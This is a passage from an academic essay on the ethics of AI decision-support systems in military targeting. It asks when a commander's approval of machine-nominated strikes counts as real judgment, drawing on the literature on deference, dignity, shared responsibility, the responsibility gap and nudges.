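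4. *She cannot judge the target afresh at the screen.* Opponents question whether framing really bypasses her reasoning, meaning that it influences her without engaging her capacity to respond to reasons, and whether she needs an adequate range of alternatives. Evidence about how people review machine advice, and about whether habitual approval erodes their judgment, also bears on this premise.
5. *Her approval therefore adds little or no judgment of her own, and to that extent she only ratifies.* What remains in dispute is how much judgment is enough for a choice.

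The argument fails if the commander set the weights herself and has time to review the discarded detections. It also applies to some human staff work, such as the nomination of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as a target, and those who make the argument can accept this without contradiction.

### What a commander owes the people she targets

In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, the philosopher Peter Asaro (2012) argues that nobody may take a human life without an informed and considered human decision about that life, in each use of force. He compares this to the right to due process, under which a defendant can question whether the rules fit his case and appeal to another human being's understanding. On his view, a program could not replace that human understanding even if it reached better verdicts, so a system's reliability would not be enough to justify letting commanders ratify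 whatever it proposed.

Writing about autonomous weapons, Asaro anticipated the commander's situation. An army could put a poorly trained person in front of a stream of designated targets and have her press a button to authorise each strike. Without the time or information to deliberate, he wrote, she might be "no better than an automaton". But if software can tell civilians from fighters better than soldiers can, he wants soldiers to use it as an aid.

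In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, Heyns (2017) asks whether machines can target properly and, if they can, whether they should have the power of life and death. He answers the second question with an argument from dignity that applies to enemy fighters as well as civilians. He had already argued in his report to the United Nations that a human being must decide to use lethal force and so "internalize" the loss of each life. Human Rights Watch argues that machines cannot understand the value of a life and that their algorithms reduce people to data points.

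Heyns finds no violation of dignity where humans are the "real decision makers". For decision-support systems, the dignity argument therefore depends on whether the commander only ratifies. If she does, nobody has judged that there is sufficient reason to kill the driver of the truck, even if he is a lawful target and a human approved the strike.

Sharkey (2018) warns against relying on dignity alone, because the concept is ambiguous and other weapons also compromise dignity. A gunner who shells a trench, for example, does not consider each soldier in it. Supporters of Asaro's principle could relax it to require only that someone consider the people an attack will probably kill, even if only as a group. A commander who approves all twelve nominations without opening a file would still violate this weaker duty.

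### Someone who can answer for the killing

Survivors also have a claim to an explanation. Suppose a man whose sister died in the warehouse asks why the commander accepted two expected civilian deaths to destroy the truck. If the commander weighed the matter, she can give him reasons that he can dispute, but if she only ratified, she can tell him only the label, score and rank the machine gave the target.

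Heyns warned in a 2013 report that responsibility for killings by autonomous weapons might fall into a gap between programmers, manufacturers and commanders. Decision-support systems narrow this gap because an identifiable officer approves each strike.

DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) argues that AI need not weaken accountability, because fear, faulty memory and time pressure have always made human decisions in war opaque, whereas software can record the information considered and the options rejected. This is a good point about evidence. A log could show investigators the 388 discarded detections and the four seconds the commander took to approve the truck, which would help them decide whether to blame her. But if nobody weighed two lives against the rockets, the log cannot supply that judgment.

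### Whether a careless choice wrongs the dead more

A sceptic might reply that the civilians in the warehouse die whether the commander deliberated or clicked without looking, so they seem equally wronged either way. On this view, the army should use whichever procedure kills the fewest civilians.

Defenders of the dignity argument can accept that the loss is the same and still hold that the wrong is different. Suppose two innocent people each spend ten years in prison, one after a fair trial and the other after a judge signed the verdict without reading the file. Both lose ten years, but the second can also complain that nobody considered his case. Civilians whom a commander kills by ratifying a list have a similar complaint.

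Careless approval can also affect later strikes. *Crimes of Dispassion*, an article on autonomous weapons, argues that systematic killing dehumanises both the killers and their targets, and that authorisation and routine further erode moral restraint. If approving machine-made lists has the same effect, it will probably lead to more deaths.

None of this makes a deliberate killing better in every respect. A commander who carefully decides to kill two civilians for a trivial gain probably wrongs them more than one who kills them because he overlooked them. Victims have a claim to be considered, but a commander can consider them and still decide wrongly.

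The conflict is hardest to resolve when considering each target leads to more deaths. Suppose commanders who judge every target for themselves kill twelve civilians in a month, while commanders who approve whatever a well-tested system nominates kill eight. Heyns would not allow fully autonomous weapons even if they saved many lives, and his reasoning seems to count against ratification too. Asaro would have the commanders use the better system as an adviser, but that works only if they have time to consider its advice. If they don't, four more civilians die so that a human can consider each case, and it is hard to believe that the duty to do so outweighs their lives. The dignity argument is much more convincing when the army caused the shortage of time and could fix it by giving commanders more time or staff.

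## The view that deferring can be the commander's own decision

Defenders of deference think a commander can accept the label on the truck without re-examining it and still make her own decision. Deference means adopting an advisor's verdict because one has grounds to think it more reliable than one's own. A patient who takes a prescribed dose without judging the pharmacology has still judged his doctor, and most people would say that he decided to take the medicine. Eisenhower relied on his forecasters in the same way, then decided for himself whether a short break in the storms justified the risk of invading.

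Ross (2024), in *AI and the Expert*, applies this reasoning to opaque software, whose users cannot see how it gets from inputs to outputs. Ross argues that people can reasonably defer to such software, as they do to human experts whose reasoning they cannot follow. *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?* (2023) argues instead that someone who approves an opaque system's advice without knowing the reasons behind it acts as the system's instrument, because the only reason she could give is that the AI recommended it. This is true of some operators, but a commander might add that 190 of the last 200 vehicles labelled hostile were hostile. That is still a reason someone could dispute, even though it concerns the system's record rather than the particular vehicle.

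### Judgment as a limited resource

Wood and Rebera (2026) argue in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that a person has limited capacity for judgment at any one time. In their example, a commander watches an adversary mobilise. She can handle the threats she faces now, but a second front or sabotage in her rear areas would overload her. She could keep making every decision herself, and decide worse as she tires, or she could let software sort the surveillance data or intercept incoming missiles. Choosing between these options itself takes judgment, and it requires her to be honest about her limits.

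Wood and Rebera think that, by default, a commander should not use an opaque system, and should first try more transparent software or her own subordinates. If she lacks even a minimal understanding of how the system works and what mistakes it might make, they think she should not use it at all. In their view, handing over a task can redistribute responsibility but never eliminates it.

One difficulty is that a commander has to judge her own fatigue while she is tired. She may know her limits well on Monday but misjudge them by Thursday night. It would be safer to decide before the shift which of the software's outputs she will rely on, and for what.

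### Raz and Zagzebski on authority

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave an influential account of when it is rational to follow someone else. According to his normal justification thesis, one person normally has authority over another if the second would comply better with the reasons that already apply to her by following the first person's directives than by trying to follow those reasons directly. Raz had governments and other human authorities in mind, but the idea can also be applied to a machine's labels. The commander already has reasons to strike rocket launchers and spare farm trucks. If she would do this more reliably by following the labels than by reading the images herself, she has a case for following them.

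Raz's pre-emption thesis holds that when a person accepts an authority, its directive replaces some of her own reasons instead of being added to them. In his example, two people in a dispute ask an arbitrator to rule on the basis of their arguments. If they then weigh those arguments again alongside his ruling, they count the arguments twice and defeat the purpose of asking him. Similarly, if the software labeled the truck hostile because of the long load under the tarpaulin, the commander should not treat the load as further evidence for the label.

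Raz allowed that an authority might not bind people when it makes a clear mistake, which is different from a large one. If someone adds thirty numbers, exactly one of which has a fraction, and gets a whole number, anyone can see the error without redoing the sum. An error of several thousand may be impossible to find without checking every line. A commander who sees that the software has drawn its box around a church can likewise reject the nomination without reanalysing the footage.

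In later work Raz added that authority is justified only on matters where it is better to get the right answer than to decide for oneself. Most people would not let an agency choose whom they marry, even if it chose well. People disagree about whether killing is also a decision one should make oneself. The family in the warehouse presumably cares more about whether the commander gets the answer right than how she reaches it, but Asaro and Heyns think she also owes the people she targets a human judgment.

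Linda Zagzebski extended Raz's account from action to belief in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). Another person's belief has authority for me, she argues, if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what that person believes than by working it out myself. That person's belief then replaces my own reasons on the question. Zagzebski considers this compatible with governing myself because it rests on my judgment of the authority. A commander who follows labels out of habit, or because the screen looks official, has not judged that following them is more likely to lead him to the truth than working it out himself.

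### When to override the software

Suppose the software classifies 95 per cent of vehicles correctly, and the commander, on her own, 80 per cent. Suppose also that half of the vehicles are hostile, that neither she nor the software errs more in one direction than the other, and that their errors are independent. The software's label then counts for 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 to 1, and her reading for 0.80 / 0.20 = 4 to 1. If the software labels the truck hostile and she thinks it is a farm truck, the odds that it is hostile are

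19 : 4 = 4.75 to 1

or about 83 per cent. On the question of what the truck is, she should defer.

Suppose a scout who can see the load clearly, and who is right 98 per cent of the time, reports that the load is water pipes. His report counts for 0.98 / 0.02 = 49 to 1 that the truck is harmless. The software's report counts for 19 to 1 the other way, so the combined odds are about 2.6 to 1 that the truck is harmless, and the scout's report should prevail.

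Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, sets out the main argument for pre-emption, known as the track-record argument, which he traces to Raz and Zagzebski. If an authority reliably outperforms you, any compromise between its verdicts and your own will lower your accuracy. With the figures above, the commander and the software disagree about 230 vehicles in every 1,000, and the software is right about 190 of those. She gets 950 of the 1,000 right if she always defers, but 875 if she overrides the software in a random half of the disagreements.

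Lange nevertheless rejects pre-emption for AI. An opaque system can seem infallible, and a doctor who drops her own reasoning in favour of an unexplained diagnosis has no basis for questioning it. He prefers a total evidence view, on which users give the output great weight but consider it alongside their own reasons.

The two views can lead to different decisions about a strike. If the commander doubts the label but strictly follows pre-emption, she sets her doubt aside and remains 95 per cent confident that the truck is hostile. On the total evidence view, her confidence falls to 83 per cent. If the army requires 90 per cent confidence before a strike, she approves it only if she follows pre-emption. Lange's view suits targeting better because it takes her doubt into account, and the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in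 case of doubt.

### When the errors overlap or the record does not apply

The commander's doubt counts as 4-to-1 evidence only if her errors are independent of the software's. If both rely on the same blurred drone image, a shadow in it may cause both to make the same error. The table compares independent and partly overlapping errors for 1,000 vehicles. In both columns, the software is correct on 950 vehicles and the commander on 800.

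| Who is right | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 760 | 790 |
| Only the software | 190 | 160 |
| Only the commander | 40 | 10 |
| Neither | 10 | 40 |

When she and the software agree, the odds that they are right are 76 to 1 if their errors are independent, but just under 20 to 1 if their errors overlap, which is hardly better than the software's 19 to 1 alone. Overlapping errors also make her objections less likely to be right, because the software is then right in 160 of 170 disagreements. Having her check the same image therefore adds little, however careful she is.

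Overlap affects the more accurate scout differently. If he and the software were both wrong about ten vehicles in 1,000 instead of one, he would catch 40 of the software's mistakes instead of 49, but the odds that he was right when he objected would rise from 2.6:1 to 4:1.

The software's 95 per cent accuracy is an average over the vehicles the testers used, so it may also fail to hold for the truck. If the software is right about only 70 per cent of covered trucks in towns, the odds in favour of its label are 7 to 3. The commander's judgment, at 4 to 1, then outweighs it, provided her own 80 per cent accuracy still holds.

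Even a correct accuracy figure can mislead the commander if hostile vehicles are rare. If only one vehicle in twenty is hostile, the odds that a given vehicle is hostile are 1 to 19 before the software examines it. A hostile label that multiplies those odds by 19 raises them only to even, so half of the vehicles labelled hostile are harmless. She needs to know whether "95 per cent" means the share of all vehicles that the software classified correctly or the share of its hostile labels that were correct.

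Lange lists four grounds for withholding or revisiting deference:

- The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

He concludes that few current AI systems would easily qualify as authorities, though some clinically validated medical imaging tools come close. Targeting software is harder to validate because an army may never learn what was in a truck it destroyed, whereas a hospital can follow up its patients.

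### Deferring on moral questions

Correctly labelling someone as a lawful target does not settle whether to attack him. Wood and Rebera mention the "naked soldier" cases, in which a soldier finds an enemy bathing or enjoying the sunshine. The enemy is a lawful target, and a system might correctly identify him as one, but many soldiers have felt that they should not shoot.

Deferring on questions of value seems worse to many philosophers than deferring on questions of fact. Covaci (2019) contrasts a student who believes her professor about physics with someone who believes that capital punishment is wrong because a reliable moral expert told him so. Only the second seems odd, even if the professor and the expert are both right.

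Alison Hills offered an explanation in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). Her character Eleanor enjoys eating meat, begins to wonder whether it is wrong, and takes a trustworthy friend's word that it is. Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but she does not understand why. For Hills, moral understanding includes being able to explain a verdict and to work out what would follow if the reasons changed. A commander who accepts on trust that two civilian deaths are not excessive could not say whether three would be excessive, or whether two would be if the launcher had run out of rockets. Hills does not object to advice that helps people see the reasons for themselves.

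David Enoch replied in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) with an example about war. Suppose he tends to support his country's wars at first and regret it later, while a friend has been right about them more often. If he relies on his own judgment, he knowingly runs a greater risk of supporting an unjust war. Enoch argues that he should defer to the friend, because people have a duty to reduce their risk of wronging others. In *A plea for moral deference* (2023), Sreenivasan adds that people take moral advice all the time and that philosophers are too sceptical of it.

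Howell (2014), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, holds that someone who could learn a moral truth by other means only through substantial effort or sacrifice should perhaps almost always defer, even though deferring can still be less than ideal. So Hills can be right about what Eleanor lacks while Enoch is right about what she should do.

James Fritz makes a similar argument about software in *Deference to opaque systems and morally exemplary decisions* (*AI and Society*, 2024). Critics object that people who follow an opaque system do not act from an appreciation of the reasons that make their decision right. Fritz argues that even if such decisions are less than exemplary, this is no reason to avoid deferring to a system that reliably recommends the right action. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) cite his paper as a general defence of deferring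 to decision-support systems under certain conditions, but they also warn that software that nominates targets may let people offload the morally weighty decision about who lives or dies.

Enoch and Fritz make a good case that a commander should not let civilians die for the sake of her own moral understanding. But their arguments apply only if she has grounds to believe that her advisor is morally more reliable than she is, which is hard to establish when the advisor is a ranking rule.

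### Whether proportionality can be deferred

*Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey 2025) warns that decision-support systems may reduce a commander's judgment of proportionality to a numerical computation, and that an algorithm may then seem to justify strikes that break the law.

Dorsey sees the software as the next step in a longer trend. One of her examples is the non-combatant casualty cutoff value, the most civilian deaths a commander could accept without asking a superior. The United States had dropped it from its doctrine by 2018. The cutoff determined who had to approve a strike, not whether the strike was lawful. But a commander with a cutoff of ten could easily come to regard nine deaths as acceptable.

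An advisor's accuracy on proportionality also seems hard to measure. Investigators can sometimes establish whether a truck carried rockets, but physical evidence won't show them whether two deaths were excessive. Developers could compare the software's verdicts with those of experienced commanders, but this would measure agreement with commanders, and a panel of human rights lawyers might well judge differently. Without a track record, the main argument for deferring has no figure like the 19 to 1 to start from.

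The law supports the same conclusion. The First Additional Protocol requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to refrain from disproportionate attacks. A commander often asks a military lawyer for advice, and the lawyer can give her reasons to weigh. But if she accepts a verdict that comes without reasons, whether from a human or a machine, she has not done the weighing herself.

She can still defer on many of the facts that go into the judgment, such as how many people are in the warehouse and how likely the bomb is to destroy the launcher. But even factual estimates can depend partly on values, because someone has to decide how small a risk of death the software may round down to zero.

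A commander might also commit in advance to stop and reconsider whenever the software warns that the harm looks excessive, while giving no weight to a rating that the harm is acceptable. A mistaken warning would delay her, which matters if the truck is about to fire on the town, but trusting a mistaken rating could kill a family. *Why AI may undermine phronesis and what to do about it* (Tsai and Ku, 2024) proposes a similar principle for living with superintelligent AI, "epistemic heed", under which people should use their own reason as much as possible while heeding the system's output whenever possible.

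### Where deference becomes abdication

Abdication means accepting a verdict without grounds to think it more reliable than one's own, or on a question one has a duty to judge oneself. A commander who relies on the software defers, and does not abdicate, if she meets four conditions:

1. She has evidence that it performs well on targets like this one, in conditions like these, and better than she would in the time available.
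2. The question is one she may hand over. What the object is qualifies, and whether the expected harm is excessive does not.
3. She knows what would make her stop relying on it, and has the information, time and authority to act on that.
4. She has chosen to rely on it and can explain why.

The third condition is hard to meet because people often follow automated advice too readily and sometimes ignore good advice. A commander who always defers may also lose the skill she needs to recognise a bad label.

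Suppose the commander with twelve nominations reads a test report before her shift. In similar towns, 95 per cent of the vehicles in the open that the software labelled hostile were hostile. The testers did not examine buildings or covered loads. Six of her twelve nominations are vehicles in the open, each with an estimate of no civilian casualties. She spends ten seconds on each, looking for anything out of place, and accepts the six labels. That leaves her nine minutes for the other six nominations, or 90 seconds each instead of 50.

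She has deferred on those six labels, but she still has to judge proportionality, which means deciding whether destroying six hostile vehicles justifies the risk to civilians. The estimate of zero casualties assumes that the labels are correct. If each vehicle has one driver and each label has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, she should expect 6 × 0.05 = 0.3 civilian deaths across the six strikes. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one driver is a civilian is about 26 per cent.

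The truck has a covered load, so the test report gives her no grounds to trust its label. She can ask the scout. If he confirms that the load is rockets, she can rely on him for that, but she must then weigh the two expected deaths herself. The buildings on the list also fail the first condition. She cannot defer on the order of the list, because the ranking depends on a weight for civilian lives that she did not set. If 90 seconds is too short to judge a nomination, she can reject it or ask for more time. If she approves it anyway, she abdicates, though superiors who refused her the time would share the blame.

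A second commander, who has never seen a test report, might study every image for the full fifty seconds and approve all twelve nominations because she thinks the software is probably right. She works harder than the first commander did on the six vehicles, but she abdicates every decision. A third commander, who knows nothing about the software's record, might approve the same six vehicles in ten seconds each. A log would show the same clicks for the first and third commanders, so an investigator would have to ask both what would have made them refuse.

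## The view that authorship is shared

Some writers think it is a mistake to ask which one person made the decision to strike the truck. The commander approved it, an analyst confirmed the label and an engineer wrote the ranking rule, so each may have supplied part of the judgment. In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), Anna Rosalie Greipl of the Geneva Academy argues against looking for human control at one fixed point. She describes the relation between people and a decision-support system as "distributed and dynamic", beginning with the choice to invest in one system over another and continuing through development, use and later evaluation.

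One of her examples is software that looks for threats in the way people walk. If its developers assumed that everyone walks like the people in the training data, the software may flag a civilian on crutches as a threat. An officer who shares the assumption will probably not notice the error, so the mistaken idea of what a threat looks like is his as well as theirs.

Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, goes further and includes the machine. She holds that agency, the capacity to decide and act, arises from the interaction between people and software. She places these interactions on a spectrum, from those that allow more human agency to those that allow more machine agency. A commander who opens the drone footage and questions the label is nearer the human end than one who approves all twelve nominations at once.

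### Who would share it

The table lists people who helped decide whether the truck would be bombed.

| Contributor | What they settled | What they did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Those who chose and labelled the training data | What a rocket launcher looks like | Where the army would use the software |
| Engineers who set the detection threshold and the weight w | Which objects reach an analyst, and how far each expected civilian death lowers a target's rank | What was in the truck or the warehouse |
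| Officials who wrote the rules of engagement | Which targets the commander may approve | Which targets she would see |
| A senior officer who set a quota of approvals | How long anyone could spend on each nomination | Which nominations needed more time |
| The analyst | That the label "hostile" could stand | How the commander would use it |
| The commander | That the strike would go ahead | What weight the ranking gave to civilians |

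A real list could be far longer. Nadibaidze and colleagues report that thousands of people labelled and organised data for Maven early on. They also cite an estimate that intelligence staff perform 85 to 90 per cent of targeting. On quotas, they quote a source who told the Israeli magazine *+972* about work with Gospel: "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". The Israeli military says its systems are merely tools and that human analysts identify the targets. An officer who set such a quota would never see the truck, but he would have influenced how carefully anyone looked at it.

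Contributing to a strike is not enough to make someone an author of it, or the people who refined the drone's fuel would be authors too. Research on teamwork and group action suggests several ways to decide which contributions count.

### Distributed cognition

In *Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins (1995) studied how a team of up to ten sailors on a US Navy ship worked out the ship's position near land, which they did about every three minutes. Two sailors, one on each side, sighted landmarks and reported the bearings. A recorder wrote the bearings down and read them aloud, and a plotter drew them on a chart as lines that crossed at the ship's position. Hutchins treats the team and its tools as a single cognitive system, with abilities that nobody could predict by studying its members one at a time.

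The people who made the chart had also done part of the calculation years earlier. In the same way, an engineer who set w at 0.5 last spring did part of tonight's weighing of rockets against civilians.

Distributed cognition requires only that information pass from one part of the system to the next in a usable form, so both software and a compass qualify as parts. The model is useful for explaining how a strike came about and where an error entered. It is less useful for deciding authorship, because a ship's position, unlike the decision to strike, does not depend on what anyone values. A team can calculate the position without any member judging the whole problem. A targeting team could likewise process every fact about the truck without anyone considering whether destroying it was worth two lives.

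Involving more people does not guarantee better judgment either. Hutchins simulated groups of simple neural networks interpreting the same situation and found that more communication was not always better. Networks that strongly influenced one another from the start could agree before they had made much use of their own evidence. If five analysts all see the word "hostile" before they look at the footage, their agreement may be worth little more than one analyst's opinion.

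### Shared intention

The philosopher Michael Bratman asks what makes two people who walk side by side count as walking together. In *Shared Agency* (2014) he gives roughly these conditions:

1. Each intends that they walk together.
2. Each intends that they do so because both of them intend it, and by following individual plans that fit together.
3. Both know all this, and each knows that the other knows.

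The commander and the analyst beside her could meet these conditions. Both intend to stop the rocket fire together, they adjust their plans to each other, and neither hides anything. The engineer who chose the detection threshold for a contractor two years ago could not meet them, because he has never heard of the town and intended only to build a working detector.

Bratman's account therefore excludes some of the people who did most to shape the list. Scott Shapiro relaxed it in *Massively Shared Agency* (2014) to cover large organisations, whose members may follow a common plan without caring whether it succeeds. His version could include the officer who set the quota, but probably not someone who drew boxes around trucks for an hourly wage without knowing why.

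People can share an intention without sharing a judgment. The analyst and the commander both want to stop the rockets, but he may have confirmed the label on the understanding that she would decide whether two deaths were acceptable. If she never does, neither of them has made that decision, even though they have the same purpose.

Software does not easily meet the first condition. It may have something that works like a goal, such as keeping valuable targets at the top of the list, but it can pursue that goal without intending that it and the commander do anything together. On Margaret Gilbert's stricter rival account, people who act together owe it to one another to do their parts, which rules out anything that cannot have obligations.

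### Collaborator or instrument

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, thinks machines can collaborate with people under less demanding conditions. He distinguishes kinds of agency by what an agent can do. A robot that searches a room for objects and puts them in a bucket has basic agency. A self-driving car also follows rules, and somebody supervises it and can stop it, so Nyholm calls its agency "supervised and deferential". A responsible agent can also understand criticism and either defend its conduct or change it, which the car cannot do.

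Nyholm argues that a military robot collaborates with people because they set its goals and supervise its work. He compares this to an adult and a child who rob a bank together. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the adult planned the robbery and would step in if necessary, so the adult is responsible. To decide which humans are most responsible for a robot, Nyholm asks who supervises it, who can stop it, whose preferences it follows, who can best observe it and who broadly understands how it works.

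In the case of the truck, these questions have different answers. The commander can stop the strike, the software follows the engineers' preferences about civilian risk, the analysts are best placed to notice the software's mistakes, and the engineers understand the software best. This supports the view that several people are responsible.

People can share fault for a decision without the software being their partner. If a police dog bites a bystander, both its trainer and its handler may be at fault, and this does not require the dog to have shared their plan. The same reasoning applies to targeting software, so it is simpler to call it an instrument. Even if the software were a collaborator, it could not defend its ranking against criticism, so by Nyholm's own test it would not be responsible for the decision.

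### Group agency

The author may be the targeting cell. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group can be an agent if it forms views about the world, has aims and acts on both. Such a group can also be fit to bear responsibility if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and get the evidence needed to judge the options, and controls which one it takes. On this model, the software needs no intentions of its own, because it can be part of how the group is organised, like a voting rule.

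Suppose three officers must decide about the truck. They agree to strike only if it is a rocket launcher and the expected harm to civilians is acceptable.

| Officer | Is it a launcher? | Is the harm acceptable? | Strike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The officers reject the strike by two to one if they vote on it directly, but they approve it if they vote on the two questions separately and combine the answers under the rule. List and Pettit use cases like this to show that a group's judgment can differ from that of most of its members.

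Targeting software can divide questions in much the same way. One team classifies the truck, another estimates the harm, and a ranking rule combines the results. The strike might then express the cell's judgment even if most of its members would have refused it. Such a group judgment would hardly satisfy Asaro or Heyns, who want a human to consider each killing.

Also, some cells probably do not form a judgment at all. Officers who notice that most of them oppose the strike, and reopen the question, are probably judging as a group. But if the teams never speak to one another and nobody can question the combined result, the cell is following a procedure, and it is hard to see why the outcome would be its own view.

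### Many hands

Sharing authorship could make it harder to hold anyone to account. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is difficult, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the results.

Suppose the strike kills a family in the warehouse. The engineer says he tested the threshold only in open country. The analyst says he expected the commander to check the label, and the commander says she relied on his check. The officer who set the quota says he never told anyone to be careless, and all four could be telling the truth.

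Thompson would judge each official by what that person contributed, and by whether ignorance or compulsion excuses it, rather than simply blame whoever was at the top or the whole organisation. He also denied that officials are excused because somebody else would have done the same. Investigators could therefore ask whether the engineer warned the army about towns, and whether the analyst had time to look at the footage. Their task would be easier if they could trace the outcome to people who understood the system, as some accounts of meaningful human control require.

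### The responsibility gap

Heyns has a more radical worry, that killings by autonomous weapons may leave a gap in responsibility, with nobody to blame. Robert Sparrow had already argued that such a gap exists in *Killer Robots* (2007). The programmers cannot fully predict or control what the weapon will do, the commander's orders do not determine its choices, and the machine cannot suffer punishment, so he concluded that we cannot fairly hold any of them responsible.

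Nyholm replies that unpredictability alone does not excuse anyone, since a person who knowingly uses a dangerous device run by a randomising algorithm is responsible for the harm it does.

With decision-support systems, the commander's approval narrows the gap in responsibility but can leave a gap in authorship. Suppose the engineer set w at 0.5 as a rough way to sort the list and expected the commander to weigh the civilian harm in each case, while the commander assumed the ranking had already accounted for it. An inquiry could blame them both, but they did not jointly author the judgment that destroying the truck was worth two deaths, because nobody made that judgment.

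### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish describes how the human nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame when it fails, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. This protects the system and the people behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which many people blamed on operator error. A valve had stuck open, but the operators believed it was shut because the light on the control panel showed only whether the system had sent the command to close it.

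Bode warns that people who approve a system's outputs may still be seen as the "key moral decision maker" although they have little real control. The commander with twelve nominations is in that position. If the army says that humans make the decisions, the public will blame her for the family's deaths and may never hear of the officer who allowed her fifty seconds per target. The view that authorship is shared draws attention to his role, but she can also use it to excuse her own.

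### Whether sharing dilutes responsibility

Defenders of the view reply that responsibility is not a fixed quantity to be divided. Michael Zimmerman argued in *Sharing Responsibility* (1985) that one person's share need not shrink because others are responsible too. If two assassins shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, neither is only half responsible. If responsibility did divide equally, an army could reduce a commander's share from 100 per cent to half a per cent by involving 199 more people, which is absurd.

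The strike on the truck is a harder case because it needed both the analyst's confirmation and the commander's approval. It resembles a case in which two assassins shoot a victim who would have survived either bullet alone. Zimmerman thinks each assassin is still as responsible as a lone killer would be, but one could reasonably answer that each did only part of what caused the death. Even so, any reduction in responsibility would depend on what each person did, not on how many names were on the approval form.

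People also cannot always escape blame by showing that they made no difference. Suppose the rules require two of three analysts to confirm a label, and all three confirm it without looking. Each can truthfully say that the other two confirmations would have been enough. Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2013), in *Attributing Responsibility*, note that people sometimes hold members of a group responsible even when their contributions made no relevant difference to the outcome. That is evidence about how people assign blame, and it does not prove them right. But if the excuse worked for one analyst, it would work for all three, and nobody would be to blame for the unchecked label.

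People may still feel less responsible in a group, whatever philosophers conclude. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, students heard over an intercom what sounded like someone having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85 per cent went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31 per cent of those who thought four others were listening. A commander who knows that three teams have already handled a nomination may likewise look at it less carefully.

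An army could reduce that risk by making a named person responsible for each question. One officer would answer for the weight w, another for the quota, and the commander for whether two deaths were acceptable that night. If she and her legal adviser both weighed that last question in full and agreed, each would have full authorship of the judgment.

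## Whether framing bypasses the commander's reasoning

Even if many people share the decision about the truck, the commander contributes judgment to it only if she is reasoning when she approves. Critics doubt that she is, because they think ranking a target high or putting a red border around its nomination can change her choice by bypassing her reasoning. If so, she cannot judge the target afresh at the screen, even though she is free to refuse it. Philosophers on both sides of this objection wrote mostly about how people choose lunches and pensions, so their arguments need some adjusting before they apply to her.

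### Acting on a rule nobody would endorse

In *The Ethics of Nudge*, Bovens (2008) discusses a school cafeteria that puts healthy food first. A student who takes an apple because it comes first is following a rule, roughly "favour the first item", that he would reject if he thought about it. Bovens considers the choice less than fully autonomous because the student does not regard the apple's position as a reason to take it.

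Bovens sees the same pattern in people who add an expensive radio when they buy a car but would never pay that much for it the next day. Once somebody points this out, they usually try to be more consistent. He also thinks the mechanisms behind nudges typically "work better in the dark".

The commander could easily be in the student's position. If she approves the truck, third on the list, and runs out of time before she reaches the radar post, the order of the list has partly determined which one she strikes. Yet she would surely deny that being near the top of a list is a reason to strike a target.

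On Bovens's view, the commander's choice might not be autonomous even if she had set the ranking weight herself. He says a dieter can freely choose to put carrots at the front of his fridge and still not act autonomously when he later takes them because they are at the front. This seems too strict for a commander who remembers why the truck ranks high, since its position stands in for reasons she has already weighed. His view fits better if she has forgotten those reasons and approves targets from the top of the list out of habit.

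Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch made a related objection in 2010. In *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, Collins quotes their argument that pushing people by means other than rational persuasion reduces their control over their own evaluations and deliberation. What people do then partly reflects the tactics of whoever arranged the choice. Gingerich (2015) quotes their stronger claim that attempts to undermine this control are, on the face of it, as threatening to liberty as open coercion. On this view, a display that steers the commander to the right target could still reduce her control over the decision.

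### Whether a frame can be a reason

Levy (2019), in *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink*, denies that nudges bypass reasoning. He counts a mental process as a reasoning mechanism if its function is to respond appropriately to reasons, even if it works quickly and unconsciously. Candidates listed first on a ballot, for example, get a small advantage. Levy suggests that voters treat first place as an implicit recommendation, and following recommendations is often rational. If officials draw the order by lot, voters are responding to a recommendation nobody made, but the mechanism is still a reasoning mechanism. The effect is strongest among voters who know little about the candidates, which suggests that people can override it when they know more.

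Levy also reinterprets an experiment on lung specialists. Given a description of a patient, 54 per cent of them ordered a CT scan. When the researchers said that a scan had been ordered but not yet performed, 71 per cent let it go ahead. The researchers attributed the difference to bias because they thought only clinical information should matter. Levy replies that another doctor's decision is evidence too.

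The guided bomb preselected on the commander's screen could be evidence in the same way if a weapons officer chose it after looking at this truck. But if the software preselects the same bomb for every vehicle, she has no second opinion to rely on.

Levy argues that someone who temporarily cannot assess a question should give more weight to what others think. He is answering critics who point out that people rely more on defaults when they are tired or distracted, and who take this as a sign that defaults exploit a failure of reasoning. His advice is sensible for a commander with only fifty seconds per nomination, provided that somebody competent has considered the target.

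Levy accepts that badly designed frames threaten autonomy, but he thinks they do so in the way lies do, by giving people bad reasons. So if the list puts the wrong targets first, the commander is still reasoning, but from a false premise.

### Shortcuts that suit their environment

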